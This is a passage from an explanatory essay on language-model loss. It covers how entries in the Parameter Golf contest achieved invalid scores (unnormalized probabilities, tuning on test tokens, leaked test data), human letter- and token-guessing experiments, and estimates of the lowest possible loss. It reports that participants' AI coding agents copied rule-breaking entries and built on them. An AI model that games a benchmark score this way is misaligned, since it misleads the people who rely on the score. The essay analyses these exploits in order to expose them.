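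The second condition is the easiest to overlook, because the loss formula uses only the probability of the token that came next. A program could assign a probability of 1 to whichever token that was and report a loss of zero. Suppose instead that a question has four equally likely answers. A program that gives each a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 2 bits. A program that gives each 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits, although it has no more information about which answer is right. Its "probabilities" sum to 3.6, and dividing each by that sum brings them back to 0.25 and the loss back to 2 bits.

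Loss cannot fall below the entropy of the text if the predictor's probabilities sum to 1. Without that requirement, loss can fall to zero, so a low score is not evidence of good prediction.

Data compression is a practical check on the first three conditions. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, uses a model's probabilities to compress the text into a file whose size is almost exactly the model's total loss in bits. To restore the text, a second copy of the program must compute the same probabilities from the part it has already restored. If computing them requires the next token, or if they sum to more than 1, no such file can exist and the score is invalid.

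### Adapting to text already scored

Once a program has scored part of a document, it can train on that part before predicting the rest, which is one form of test-time training. This can help because a document about motor racing, for example, will probably keep using racing terms and the same drivers' names. In the version that OpenAI accepted, the program scored each chunk of a document, then updated a small set of extra weights on it before scoring the next. It discarded the extra weights at the end of the document. Later entries also updated the main weights partway through the test, using documents they had already scored.

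This gives a valid probability for unseen text, because a second copy of the program could restore one chunk, make the same update and go on to the next. (Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe test-time training as adapting to the test text before scoring it, which would break the rules. OpenAI and leon2k2k2k both describe the accepted versions as scoring first.) But the loss is that of a system that keeps learning during the test. When the main weights carry over from earlier documents, the system's predictions draw on much more text than fits in the context window. Comparing its score with that of a model with fixed weights is like comparing predictors with different amounts of context.

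A related method called SLOT reversed the order. It kept the main weights fixed but tuned a small set of additional numbers to each stretch of text, and in its standard form it tuned them on the same tokens that it then scored. Maio used it with a model that had scored 1.1229 without it:

| SLOT tuning steps per window | Score (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1229 |
| 16 | 0.9462 |
| 24 | 0.8637 |
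| 48 | 0.7406 |
| 64 (one run, never submitted) | 0.6633 |

Maio had made a few other changes before the second row, but the later gains came from changing SLOT's settings. The AI models he consulted had predicted that these gains would level off after 24 to 32 steps, but they continued through 64. The method fitted 1,536 numbers to every 96 tokens, so it could store a lot of information about the answers. Anyone restoring the text would need those numbers too. Even at one bit per number, and with tokens as long as 3.7 bytes, sending them would add more than 4 bits per byte, over three times the baseline's score.

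Another participant demonstrated the fault by changing one of the tokens to be predicted and showing that predictions at other positions also changed. Maio then built a version that tuned only on text it had already scored. He reports a gain of 0.017, but his scores are 1.1775 with the corrected method and 1.1602 without it, which would mean the method made the score slightly worse. Either way, nearly all of the original advantage came from tuning on the test text before predicting it.

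### Counting word sequences

An n-gram model predicts the next token by counting what followed the same few tokens earlier. In the contest, programs built these counts during the test, as a running cache of the text they had scored. The cache took up no space in the 16-megabyte file and could pick up a name or phrase that a document kept repeating. A program would then blend the two predictions:

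blended probability = λ × network's probability + (1 − λ) × cache's probability

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. If the cache uses only earlier text and both sets of probabilities sum to 1, the blend is valid. λ can even vary from token to token, so long as the program sets it before seeing the next one.

By late March, entries with caches were reaching far lower scores than any ordinary entry. Maio scored 0.9642 with a cache, while his best entry without one scored 1.1229. On March 27, the day he published an article about the result, the organizers ruled against n-gram caches, including those in earlier entries, so his score no longer counted.

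Counting word sequences can be valid, and participants kept looking for a valid way to use it. One attempt used counts to raise the probability of likely tokens, but some of its rules first checked whether the actual next token continued the current word. Suppose that after "walk" the text continues with "ing" half the time and starts a new word half the time, and the network gives each a probability of 0.5. If the next token is "ing", the program raises the probability of "ing" to 0.8. If a new word comes next, the program leaves that word's probability at 0.5. The probabilities it would assign to the two outcomes sum to 1.3. Its average loss is 0.66 bits, but no valid predictor can average less than the entropy, which is 1 bit here. Checking the actual next token therefore breaks the second condition as well as the first, even if each set of probabilities looks correct on its own.

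Participants later removed the rules that did this. According to leon2k2k2k, the final record still used the remaining part, which matched token sequences without checking the answer.

The lowest claimed losses, between 0.8 and 1.0, came from blending the network with PPM-D, an older compression method that predicts one byte at a time. Since the network predicts whole tokens, participants had to convert its probabilities to bytes. For a token of n bytes with probability p, they gave each byte the nth root of p. These values multiply back to p, so the conversion doesn't change the network's loss on its own, but it causes a problem when the program blends the values with PPM-D's predictions.

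Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "at", "be", "in" or "so". Its first letter then determines its second. The network and the byte counter both predict this correctly, so neither can improve the other's predictions, and blending them should leave the loss at 2 bits.

| Method | First letter | Second letter | Whole word | Sum over the four words | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct conversion, blended equally | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.00 bits |
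| Root conversion, not blended | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.00 bits |
| Root conversion, blended equally | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.281 | 1.125 | 1.83 bits |

In the last row, the network overestimates the probability of the first letter and underestimates that of the second, and the byte counter makes up for the underestimate. The blend appears to beat the entropy although neither predictor has learned anything. A correct conversion adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that begin with the same bytes. When participants did this, adding PPM-D no longer improved on the network alone. The network was apparently already confident about the repetitions that PPM-D predicted well.

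This casts doubt on Paudel and Sheshappanavar's finding that counts of word sequences helped even strong entries, and the valid gain from counting was probably small. They collected 1,478 scores, but OpenAI had verified only 61 of them, and most of the others came straight from participants. They discarded scores below 0.9 as probable leaks, but a faulty blend that scored 0.95 would have stayed in the comparison and made the technique look valuable. Their average gain of 0.080 is also far larger than the verified record's total improvement in the last week, when blending was supposedly most effective.

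### Tokenizers that rewrite the text

A tokenizer with 8,192 entries uses separate entries for "the", "The" and "THE". One participant freed entries like these by converting all the text to lowercase. The model then never had to predict a capital letter, and nobody could recover the original text from its output. Its probabilities were valid for a different, easier text, and the organizers ruled the method out.

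A tokenizer called CaseOps replaced capitals with special tokens in a way that can be reversed to recover the original text. "The NASA launched." became a marker for an initial capital, "the", a marker for all capitals, "nasa" and "launched." The model has to predict each marker, but this adds little to the loss because markers follow regular patterns, such as a capital after a full stop.

Such a tokenizer also needs a separate count of the original bytes, because the rewritten text has a different length. The original sentence has 18 bytes, so a model with a total loss of 20 bits on it would score 1.11 bits per byte. If the program counted each of the two markers as an extra byte, the same predictions would score 1.00. CaseOps came with a separate record of the original byte counts to prevent this, so its score is valid for the real text. The score may even be slightly too high, because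 it ignores any probability the model gives to other token sequences that spell out the same sentence.

### Checking two thousand entries

Most participants used AI coding agents, programs that write and run code with little supervision. OpenAI found that agents made experiments easier to run and spread good ideas quickly. But when an entry that broke the rules got an unusually strong score, other participants' agents sometimes copied it and built further entries on the same mistake. On some days participants submitted hundreds of entries, more than the organizers could read, so OpenAI built an automated reviewer to flag suspicious ones for people to examine.

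The oldest problem, test text in the training data, returned on the last full day of the contest. A valid entry had just set a record of 1.0576 when several others claimed scores as low as 1.043. These other entries had all prepared their data with a program that many participants had copied from one another. The test consisted of the first 50,000 documents in the collection, but the program's default setting reserved only the first 10,000 and put the other 40,000 into the training data. Someone had found and fixed the error eight days earlier, then accidentally reintroduced it the same day. According to leon2k2k2k, that person also wrote the 1.043 entry.

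Four-fifths of the test text had leaked, yet the score fell by little more than 1%, presumably because such a small model can't memorize much in ten minutes. People noticed the drop because improvements had by then shrunk to a few thousandths of a bit. In the first week, when the record fell by a tenth in five days, they might have mistaken the same drop for a real improvement. The organizers disqualified the leaked entries, and a valid entry then set a new record of 1.0565.

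The leaked entries could have met all four scoring conditions, since none concerns the training data. Held-out loss is hard to game when the text is unseen, the probabilities sum to 1, scoring comes before adaptation and someone checks all three. These checks were possible in Parameter Golf because participants had to publish their code and train on a fixed collection. When a company reports a private model's loss on the company's own test text, outsiders usually can't do any of these checks.

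## Guessing the next letter: people compared with language models

A loss of 1.06 bits per byte is hard to interpret on its own, and an obvious benchmark is a person predicting the same text. But nobody can list a probability for each of 50,000 possible tokens, so researchers have had to infer human loss from guesses, bets and comparisons. The earliest of these experiments were attempts to measure the entropy of English, long before language models could compete with people.

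### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon tried to measure how much information each letter of English carries. Using tables of letter frequencies, he calculated that the entropy fell from 4.03 bits per letter with no context to about 3.1 when the previous two letters were known. No tables existed for longer sequences, so he used a person instead, reasoning that anyone who speaks a language has an enormous unspoken knowledge of its statistics.

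The reader sees the beginning of a passage, guesses the next letter, and keeps guessing until one is correct. The alphabet has 27 symbols, the letters A to Z and the space. In one sample of 102 symbols, the reader needed one guess for 79 of them, two guesses for 8, and more than five for another 8.

The list of guess counts contains the same information as the text. Shannon explained this by imagining an identical twin of the reader, who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the counts, the twin could recover every letter. The entropy of the text therefore can't be higher than the entropy of the counts, which is easy to calculate.

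Suppose a reader gets 70% of letters on the first guess, 20% on the second and 10% on the third. If every letter were equally hard, with those same three probabilities each time, the entropy would be

0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 1.16 bits

This is the upper bound. But the same counts could come from a text in which some letters are certain and others are a toss-up:

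| Share of letters | Equally likely choices | Bits for each letter | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 3 | 1.58 | 0.48 |
| Total | | | 0.68 |

A reader of this text would also be right first time on 70% of letters (all of the first group, half of the second and a third of the last). Shannon proved that no text with these counts can have a lower entropy, so 0.68 is the lower bound. In general, if q₁, q₂ and so on are the shares of letters that take one guess, two guesses and so on, then

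Σ i × (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) × log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ Σ qᵢ × log₂(1/qᵢ)

For his main experiment, Shannon took passages from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. With 100 letters of context, the reader's first guess was right 80 times out of 100, which gave bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The range people still quote for English comes from these bounds, but they are noisy. The bounds should fall as context grows, yet his upper bound was 1.7 with 13 letters of context and 2.1 with 14. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney recalculated the 100-letter result from the raw counts and got 0.65 and 1.24. When he smoothed the counts, the upper bound rose to 1.43.

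Someone could come close to the upper bound in practice by taking the reader's guesses and always giving the first guess a probability of 0.80, the second 0.07, and so on, but nobody has shown that a person can predict well enough to reach the lower bound. Shannon's proof of the lower bound also assumes an ideal predictor, who always guesses letters in order of their true probability. A person's mistakes could push the calculated lower bound above the true entropy, although Shannon's rough calculations suggested that the bound was loose enough to make up for this.

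Mahoney tried to narrow the range by having a compression program play the same game. The program assigns probabilities, so he knew its actual loss as well as its two bounds. The loss lay 91% of the way from the lower bound to the upper one after 10,000 characters of a Thomas Hardy novel, and 62.5% of the way over the whole novel. He assumed that the figure for a person, who predicts better than his program, would be below 60%, and concluded that the entropy of English was 1.1 bits per character or less. That assumption is plausible, but it extrapolates to human readers from a trend in a program that used only five letters at a time.

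### Betting on letters

Shannon's method records the order of a reader's guesses but not how confident the reader was. Cover and King (1978) pointed out in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* that his bounds therefore generally don't converge to the true entropy, however many letters people guess. They had people bet on the next symbol instead.

A gambler divides all of his capital among the 27 symbols, and the bet on the correct one pays 27 for 1. If he put half of his capital on the correct symbol, he now has 13.5 times as much as before. The estimate is

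log₂ 27 − average of log₂(growth in capital)

which here is 4.75 − 3.75 = 1 bit, exactly the loss of a language model that gave the symbol a probability of one half. The bets therefore measure the same quantity as a model's loss. For a gambler who knows the true probabilities, the estimate settles on the entropy as the text gets longer. Anyone else does worse in the long run, so the estimate is again an upper bound.

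Twelve people at Stanford each spent about five hours betting on 75 characters from another passage of *Jefferson the Virginian*. Their average winnings imply 1.34 bits per character (given in Tune's 2013 lecture notes, *Information Theory*). Combining the twelve sets of bets lowers this to 1.25 (quoted in Teahan and Cleary, 1996, *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*). A neural network later scored 1.31 on the same 75 characters after adapting to the earlier part of the book, about as well as the people.

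Mahoney notes that people betting on the next letter tend to put too much money on unlikely outcomes, as they do in lotteries, which makes the text seem less predictable than it is. Betting is also so slow that Cover and King's result is based on about one sentence.

Both experiments used very few readers and the same biography, so neither is strong evidence about English in general. Shannon remarked that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry usually led to worse scores than ordinary literary prose. The 27-symbol alphabet also leaves out capitals, digits and punctuation, which a modern language model has to predict.

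### Larger guessing experiments

Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, repeated Shannon's experiment with workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They collected about 173,000 guessed characters of news text and estimated the entropy rate of English at roughly 1.22 bits per character.

This estimate is close to the earlier results, but it depends on which workers were counted. Leaving out the worse half of the sessions lowered it by about 0.2 bits. Bored or hurried readers make English look less predictable, so there is good reason to leave out careless sessions, but it is hard to decide how many to exclude.

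Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Entropy of Ukrainian*, show how much this can matter. In January 2026, 184 volunteers guessed letters in sentences from five Ukrainian news articles, starting with 70 characters of context. After removing 30 sessions that looked suspiciously good or lucky, the researchers calculated the upper bound with different shares of the worst sessions left out:

| Worst sessions left out | Upper bound (bits per character) |
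|---|---|
| None | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.38 |
| 65% | 1.20 |
| 80% | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.33 |

They chose 65% and reported 1.20. But the best sessions come from readers who were lucky or got easy sentences, as well as from skilled readers. Selecting sessions by score can therefore produce a figure below the true entropy instead of an upper bound on it. The 0.33 in the last row is almost certainly such a figure.

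Lavreniuk and colleagues also tested nine language models on the same sentences, and all nine had a loss below 1.20. Google's Gemma-3 scored 0.980 with 1 billion parameters and 0.717 with 27 billion. The models also had to predict capitals and punctuation, and the sentences came from articles published after the models' training data ended. Human loss is therefore not the lowest possible. A reader's loss is the entropy of the text plus the extra loss from the reader's own errors, so it gives only an upper bound on the entropy. The largest Gemma model gives a much lower upper bound than people do.

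The researchers suspected that the models had overfitted to news writing, because the best losses came close to the human lower bound of 0.599. This is weak evidence of overfitting. They calculated the lower bound as Σ qᵢ × log₂ i, which gives a smaller number than Shannon's formula (0.41 instead of 0.65 on Shannon's own 100-letter counts). In any case, a model that predicts better than people could fall below a bound calculated from human guesses without having overfitted.

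### Guessing tokens

Letter experiments do not show how well people would do at a language model's actual task, which is to predict the next token of ordinary web text. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022). They paid $30 an hour to 60 participants, who were staff and advisers of their laboratory and members of a Facebook group. On a website, each participant read a passage from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, guessed the most likely next token, saw the right answer and moved on to the next token.

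Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and even a model with 125 million parameters did better than every player. Practice made little difference. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. Shlegeris and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 50 people, with their guesses combined, predicted 28% of the words in a podcast and GPT-2 predicted 36%.

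Accuracy counts only the first guess, whereas loss depends on the probability assigned to the right answer. To estimate human perplexity, Shlegeris and colleagues showed 54 people a prompt and two candidate tokens. One was the true next token, and the other usually came from the smallest version of GPT-2. Participants rated how likely the first candidate was to be the true one, choosing from eleven probabilities ranging from 1% to 99%.

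With enough comparisons of this kind, one can calculate the probability a person gives to the true token. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, and a participant thinks the second is half as likely as the true one and the third a quarter as likely. These relative likelihoods add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so the participant gives the true token a probability of 1/1.75, or about 0.57. Nobody could make every comparison with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues sampled around ten alternatives for each prompt and weighted the answers to correct for how GPT-2 had chosen those alternatives.

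By this measure, too, people did worse than the small language models, though the size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. The estimate rests on 120 prompts and assumes that all the participants would give the same probabilities. Using so few rivals makes any predictor's loss look lower than it is, including people's. Other problems make people's loss look higher. Some participants found the scoring confusing, none could express a probability more extreme than 1% or 99%, and one overconfident answer adds a lot to the loss. Shlegeris and colleagues concluded only that human perplexity is high and that they had no good way to measure it precisely.

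They also worried that people were unused to tokens, which often begin or end mid-word. When they counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap in accuracy shrank considerably. It may have shrunk because people no longer had to guess how the tokenizer splits words, or because the filter removed many rare names that appear in the models' training data but that people don't know. The accuracy result is still the most direct evidence available, since the people and the models predicted the same text.

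Psychologists also measure human prediction with the cloze task, in which people complete a sentence such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". A word's cloze probability is the share of people who supply it. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares such data with language models' predictions and notes that the data are expensive to collect.

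*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) explains that cloze data are unreliable for unlikely words, so they can't be used to calculate a human loss. If none of 100 people suggests a word, its probability might be one in 200 or one in a million. The word would add 7.6 bits to the total loss in the first case and 19.9 in the second.

### Where the figure of 0.7 came from

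In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen argued that the last bits of loss require understanding, using 0.7 bits per character as the human level. A reader objected online that the figure had no clear source. Estimates Branwen had collected elsewhere ranged from 0.6 to over 2 bits, and the reader wrote that GPT-3 might already have beaten people, given so much uncertainty.

Branwen replied that 0.7 was his own judgment. He had started from the bottom of Shannon's range (0.6), an estimate by the physicist Peter Grassberger (0.8), and various upper bounds, the lowest being 1.3. He then rounded down because he thought such experiments understate people's ability. The experiments give participants little practice, for example, and use formal prose with no puzzles or complicated chains of cause and effect. He added that the true figure might be nearer 0.6.

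Neither of the two low numbers measures human performance. The 0.6 is Shannon's lower bound. The 0.8 comes from Grassberger (2002), *Data Compression and Entropy Estimates by Non-sequential Recursive Pair Substitution*, which reports 1.82 bits per character from compressing Project Gutenberg books and reaches 0.8 only by extending the results to infinitely long text. The lowest figure that people had demonstrably reached was about 1.25, from Cover and King's combined bets. People may well be better than that, as Mahoney's simulation suggests, but 0.7 is close to the most favorable reading of the evidence. Shlegeris and colleagues' players did not improve in five hours, which is some evidence against the idea that lack of practice explains the difference.

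### Did GPT-3 already predict better than people?

After GPT-3's release, Daniel Kokotajlo, who was trying to forecast when AI would reach human level, asked where a person would fall on GPT-3's loss graphs. He had worried that predicting internet text as well as a person might require human-level intelligence, in which case a later GPT that reached human-level loss would have it. But if GPT-3 already predicted text better than people, the worry was mistaken, because GPT-3 was plainly worse at reasoning. Its successors might also keep serious blind spots however far their loss fell. This made him expect human-level AI somewhat later.

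Branwen agreed that if GPT-3 matched people at prediction without having learned logic or causal reasoning as well as they had, his own argument from prediction to understanding would be false. A model could make up for missing the important parts of language by being very good at the easy parts, such as stock phrases and quotations. But he denied that GPT-3 had matched people.

Part of the confusion came from a presentation in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro compared GPT-2's and GPT-3's perplexities on the Penn Tree Bank with a perplexity of 12 for people. Branwen pointed out that the human score was for a different text, the One Billion Word benchmark. He also saw no way to convert the old estimates from bits per character to perplexity per token. As far as he could tell, GPT-3 was still well short of human performance.

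The human figure of 12 is useless as evidence for either side because, according to Shlegeris and colleagues, the researchers who produced it never measured how well people predict. They instead asked people to rate how human various sentences sounded, fitted a curve relating the ratings to the perplexities of some weak language models, and extended the curve far beyond those models to the rating for human writing. This is a worse fault than the mismatch of texts.

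Another commenter in the discussion tried the conversion that Branwen had avoided. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is 2.50 bits per token, or 0.62 bits per character at four characters per token. The commenter compared this with a range of 0.65 to 1.10 for the lower bound on human prediction and concluded that GPT-3 was probably well beyond human level. The range apparently came from a paper by Levitin and Reingold (1994), who had refined Shannon's guessing method.

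The arithmetic is right, but the answer changes with the number of characters per token:

| Characters per token | Where the figure comes from | GPT-3's loss (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | GPT-2's tokenizer on the Pile | 0.73 |
| 4.0 | The commenter's estimate | 0.62 |
| 4.3 | WebText2 | 0.58 |

If people score 0.7 bits per character, as Branwen estimates, GPT-3 predicts text better than they do if its tokens average more than about 3.6 characters, and worse if they average fewer. If people score 1.3, the figure from Shannon's experiment, GPT-3 is better unless its tokens average fewer than 1.9 characters. The result therefore depends mostly on which human figure one accepts. No conversion between units can settle the comparison, because Shannon's figures come from a biography without punctuation and GPT-3's loss comes from other text.

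Shlegeris and colleagues' accuracy test avoids the conversion, and GPT-3 was right nearly twice as often as the people. Kokotajlo's premise was therefore very probably correct, and human-level loss doesn't imply human-level thought. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that the models may have done better partly because they store much more general knowledge. That explanation supports Kokotajlo's point.

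The explanation also fits evidence from reading. People tend to slow down at words they didn't expect. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that as language models became better at predicting text, their probabilities matched reading times more closely up to a point, then less closely. The paper suggests that the memory of large models, which far exceeds a person's, may be one reason for the later decline.

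A model can have a lower average loss than a person and still be worse at reasoning. Suppose that in a passage of 1,000 tokens, the model's loss is half a bit lower than the person's on each of 990 tokens, because it has learned more names and stock phrases. On each of the other 10 tokens, which depend on following an argument, its loss is 10 bits higher. The model's total loss is then 495 − 100 = 395 bits lower than the person's, or about 0.4 bits per token.

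Branwen's argument therefore holds only for a model that also matches people on the 10 hard tokens. Kokotajlo's expectation of lasting blind spots doesn't follow from the calculation, because later models could also improve on the hard tokens.

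## Estimates of the lowest possible loss on human text

People's guesses set only an upper limit on the entropy of text, and large language models now set a tighter upper limit, but neither shows what the entropy is. To estimate it, researchers measure the losses of models of increasing size, fit a curve to them and calculate the loss the curve would approach if model size increased without limit. Claims that language models are close to the lowest possible loss mostly depend on such estimates, which differ greatly.

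### Two laws that could not both hold

Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign in 2020 that their models' losses were leveling off, but they noticed that two of their own laws would eventually contradict each other. Under the compute law, a developer who spends compute in the best way can keep lowering the loss. The amount of training text grows slowly in that case, roughly as compute to the power 0.26, and the data law sets a lowest possible loss for any given amount of text. Their published constants give these values, in nats per token:

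| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Training tokens | Loss under the compute law | Lowest loss under the data law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 130 billion | 2.11 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 440 billion | 1.68 | 1.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 trillion | 1.33 | 1.41 |

In the last row, the compute law predicts a loss that is impossible under the data law.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the two laws cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. They warned that small changes in the exponents could move the crossing by a factor of ten in either direction. The rounded constants behind the table put it near 100,000 petaflop/s-days and 1.5 nats. The laws had to fail at or before the crossing. More tentatively, Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that a model at that point would have extracted all the reliable information in the text, which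 would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the entropy per token. At WebText2's 4.3 characters per token, that is about 0.57 bits per character.

The Chinchilla results removed most of the contradiction between the compute law and the data law. If training text grows as compute to the power 0.5, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, then under the data law loss can fall as compute to the power −0.048. This is almost as fast as the compute law's −0.050, so the two laws cross only far beyond any realistic compute budget. The earlier crossing therefore resulted from the early advice to train very large models on little text, and its loss of 1.7 nats is poor evidence about the entropy of English.

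### Fitting a constant

Henighan and colleagues took a more direct route by adding a constant to the power law. This worked for images but not for language, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a researcher has models with 1 million to 1 billion parameters, and their losses follow Kaplan and colleagues' parameter law exactly. That law has no floor at all. But a formula with a floor of 0.5 nats per token fits the same models almost as well:

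| Parameters | Loss with no floor | Loss with a floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| 32 million | 3.09 | 3.07 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| 1 trillion | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.50 |

Over the measured range, the two formulas' predictions differ by at most about 0.02 nats, which is the typical difference between training runs that differ only in random seed, so the researcher could not tell which formula was right. Even for a model a thousand times larger than the largest one measured, the predictions would differ by only 0.1 nats.

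Hoffmann and colleagues had larger models and varied the amount of text separately, so they could fit a constant for language. They got 1.69 nats per token on MassiveText, and Besiroglu and colleagues' refit raised it to about 1.82. The two constants differ by less than 8% and come from largely the same training runs. But suppose a model has a measured loss of 1.94 on that text, roughly what the published formula predicts for Chinchilla:

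| Assumed floor | Reducible loss left at 1.94 | Share of the total loss | Share of it removed by reaching 1.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.69 | 0.25 | 13% | 24% |
| 1.82 | 0.12 | 6% | 50% |

The refit halves the estimated room for improvement, so a later gain of 0.06 nats would be a quarter of the remaining distance under the original constant and half of it under the refitted one. This sensitivity gets worse as models improve, because the reducible loss is the measured loss minus an estimated constant, and an error in the constant matters more as that difference shrinks.

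Assuming about four bytes per token, the two constants correspond to 0.61 and 0.66 bits per byte. Several recent models have lower losses than these on ordinary web text, so neither constant can be the entropy of English in general. Either could still be right for MassiveText, which is a different mixture.

### What else ends up in the constant

A fitted constant includes every source of loss that did not shrink during the experiment. For example, if all the models trained on 300 billion tokens, the published Chinchilla formula implies a fitted constant of 1.94 instead of 1.69, because the constant would include the loss caused by limited training text. A short context window also raises the constant, and so do longer tokens if the loss is measured in nats per token.

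The estimate also depends on the assumed formula. Majumdar derives a scaling law in which only the scarcer resource limits the loss, so it uses the larger of the parameter and data terms instead of adding them. The Chinchilla sum is a special case that applies when the two are in balance. Fitting Majumdar's formula to the same training runs would probably give a different constant for the lowest possible loss.

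The constant may be the limit only of transformers trained in the usual way. LSTMs matched transformers early in a passage but fell behind later, so a constant fitted to LSTMs would probably have been too high, and a future design might show that the constant fitted to transformers is too high as well. Cagnetta and colleagues note that convolutional networks, an older design best known from image recognition, can learn more from limited data than transformers do on artificial languages with a simple hierarchical structure. They suggest that an undiscovered kind of network might learn natural language faster too. Faster learning wouldn't by itself lower the limit for unlimited data, but it would lower the loss that developers can reach with the data they have.

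Their own measurements are evidence against the strong version of this view, at least over short stretches of text. They estimated the entropy of the next token at different context lengths using several kinds of transformer and two very different systems. Mamba is a network that carries a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token, and infini-gram counts how often sequences of any length occur. With enough training text, the estimates approached the same curve. If each design had its own limit, the curves should have leveled off at different values. However, the test covered only a few tens of tokens, and better designs would probably help most over longer distances.

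### A floor for web text from 2026

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made the most recent of these estimates. They took 96 passages of English prose from Common Crawl's August 2026 collection, choosing pages that mentioned a date between June and August so that models were unlikely to have trained on them. They gave each model up to 1,024 tokens of a passage, used the first 64 only as context, and reported the loss per byte.

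They measured 77 public checkpoints, or saved copies of models, but estimated the floor from a smaller group of 28 settings in five families. A setting is two or more models of about the same size, such as three copies trained from different random seeds. The largest models in this group had about 15 billion parameters. For each family, they used the formula

loss = E + A / N^α + c / N^γ

where N is the total parameter count and E is a floor that all five families share. The last term is the amount by which averaging the predictions of many such models would lower the loss. They estimated it directly from pairs and groups of models. The middle term is the reducible loss that remains after averaging. They then tried many values of E, refitted A and α for each family every time, and kept every value whose squared error was no more than about 26% above the minimum.

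The best-fitting estimate of the entropy was 0.317 nats per byte, or 0.458 bits. Based on the smaller models, values from 0.375 to 0.508 bits per byte looked plausible. The base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model that was not part of the fit, had a measured loss of 0.481 bits per byte. Apart from sampling error, the entropy cannot be higher than a loss that some model has achieved, so the range was cut off at 0.481 bits, which removed about a fifth of it.

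The remaining range gives very different pictures of how close the best models are:

| Model | Measured loss (bits per byte) | Gap to the working floor of 0.458 | Gap to the lowest floor, 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.195 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.527 | 0.070 | 0.152 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.509 | 0.051 | 0.133 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.491 | 0.033 | 0.115 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.481 | 0.024 | 0.106 |

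At the working floor, only 5% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss is reducible. The share is 22% at the lowest floor and zero at the highest. The assumed floor also affects how large DeepSeek's improvement from V3 to V4-Pro seems. The loss fell by 0.046 bits per byte, which is about two-thirds of V3's reducible loss at the working floor but less than a third at the lowest.

For weaker models, much of the gap to the working floor has been measured. The 9.7-billion-parameter model in Delphi, an open family that was part of the fit, had an average loss of 0.644 bits across three training runs. Averaging the three copies' predictions lowers this to 0.628, so at least 0.016 bits were reducible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lower loss on the same passages proves that at least 0.162 bits were. That is 87% of the distance from the Delphi model's loss to the working floor, and only the remaining 13% is extrapolated. No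 better model was available for comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so its entire gap is extrapolated, and nobody has shown by measurement that any of its loss on these passages is reducible.

The floor also depends on a long extrapolation, since it comes from extending five curves, each fitted to one model family, to infinite size. Such a curve does not account for gains from better data, longer training or a different design. Assuming the working floor, halving the reducible loss of the Qwen2.5 models takes about 23 times as many parameters. On the Qwen2.5 curve, a model would need roughly 80 trillion parameters to match DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion.

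The choice of formula is uncertain here as well. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared a version that uses a single power law for all the reducible loss with one that uses separate terms. On the recent text, both predicted the losses of Qwen models left out of the fit equally well, with typical errors of 0.0032 nats per byte, about a fifth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated gap.

### Is the working floor too high or too low?

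The working floor could be too high because the smaller models trained on limited amounts of older text. Every Pythia model trained on 300 billion tokens of text collected years before 2026. Even an infinitely large Pythia would have no information about the events of summer 2026, and its loss would level off above the entropy. Since the formula has no separate term for training data, E may include some of this excess loss.

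An earlier estimate may have been too high. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues once used a floor of 0.630 bits per byte for C4, a collection of web pages from 2019, and they still use it when comparing formulas. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.621 on the same passages and GLM-4.5 scored 0.602. These models may have trained on some of the C4 text, so the comparison doesn't prove that the floor was wrong, but a floor that existing models have scored below is not a safe estimate of the entropy. The newer fit gives a floor of 0.556.

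The estimate may also err in the other direction as a measure of the entropy of *human* text, because the selection steps that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe do not screen out pages written by language models. Such pages are probably common on the web of 2026 and easier for other models to predict. Every model they scored on both collections had a lower loss on the 2026 pages than on the 2019 ones, even though the older pages were far more likely to be in its training data. Differences in subject or style could also explain this. Whatever the cause, two samples of cleaned English web pages have working floors that differ by a fifth.

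For a separate study of small models that read one byte at a time, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues limited every model to 512 bytes of context, or about a paragraph. The test text was from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They again extrapolated the losses of public models to get a working floor:

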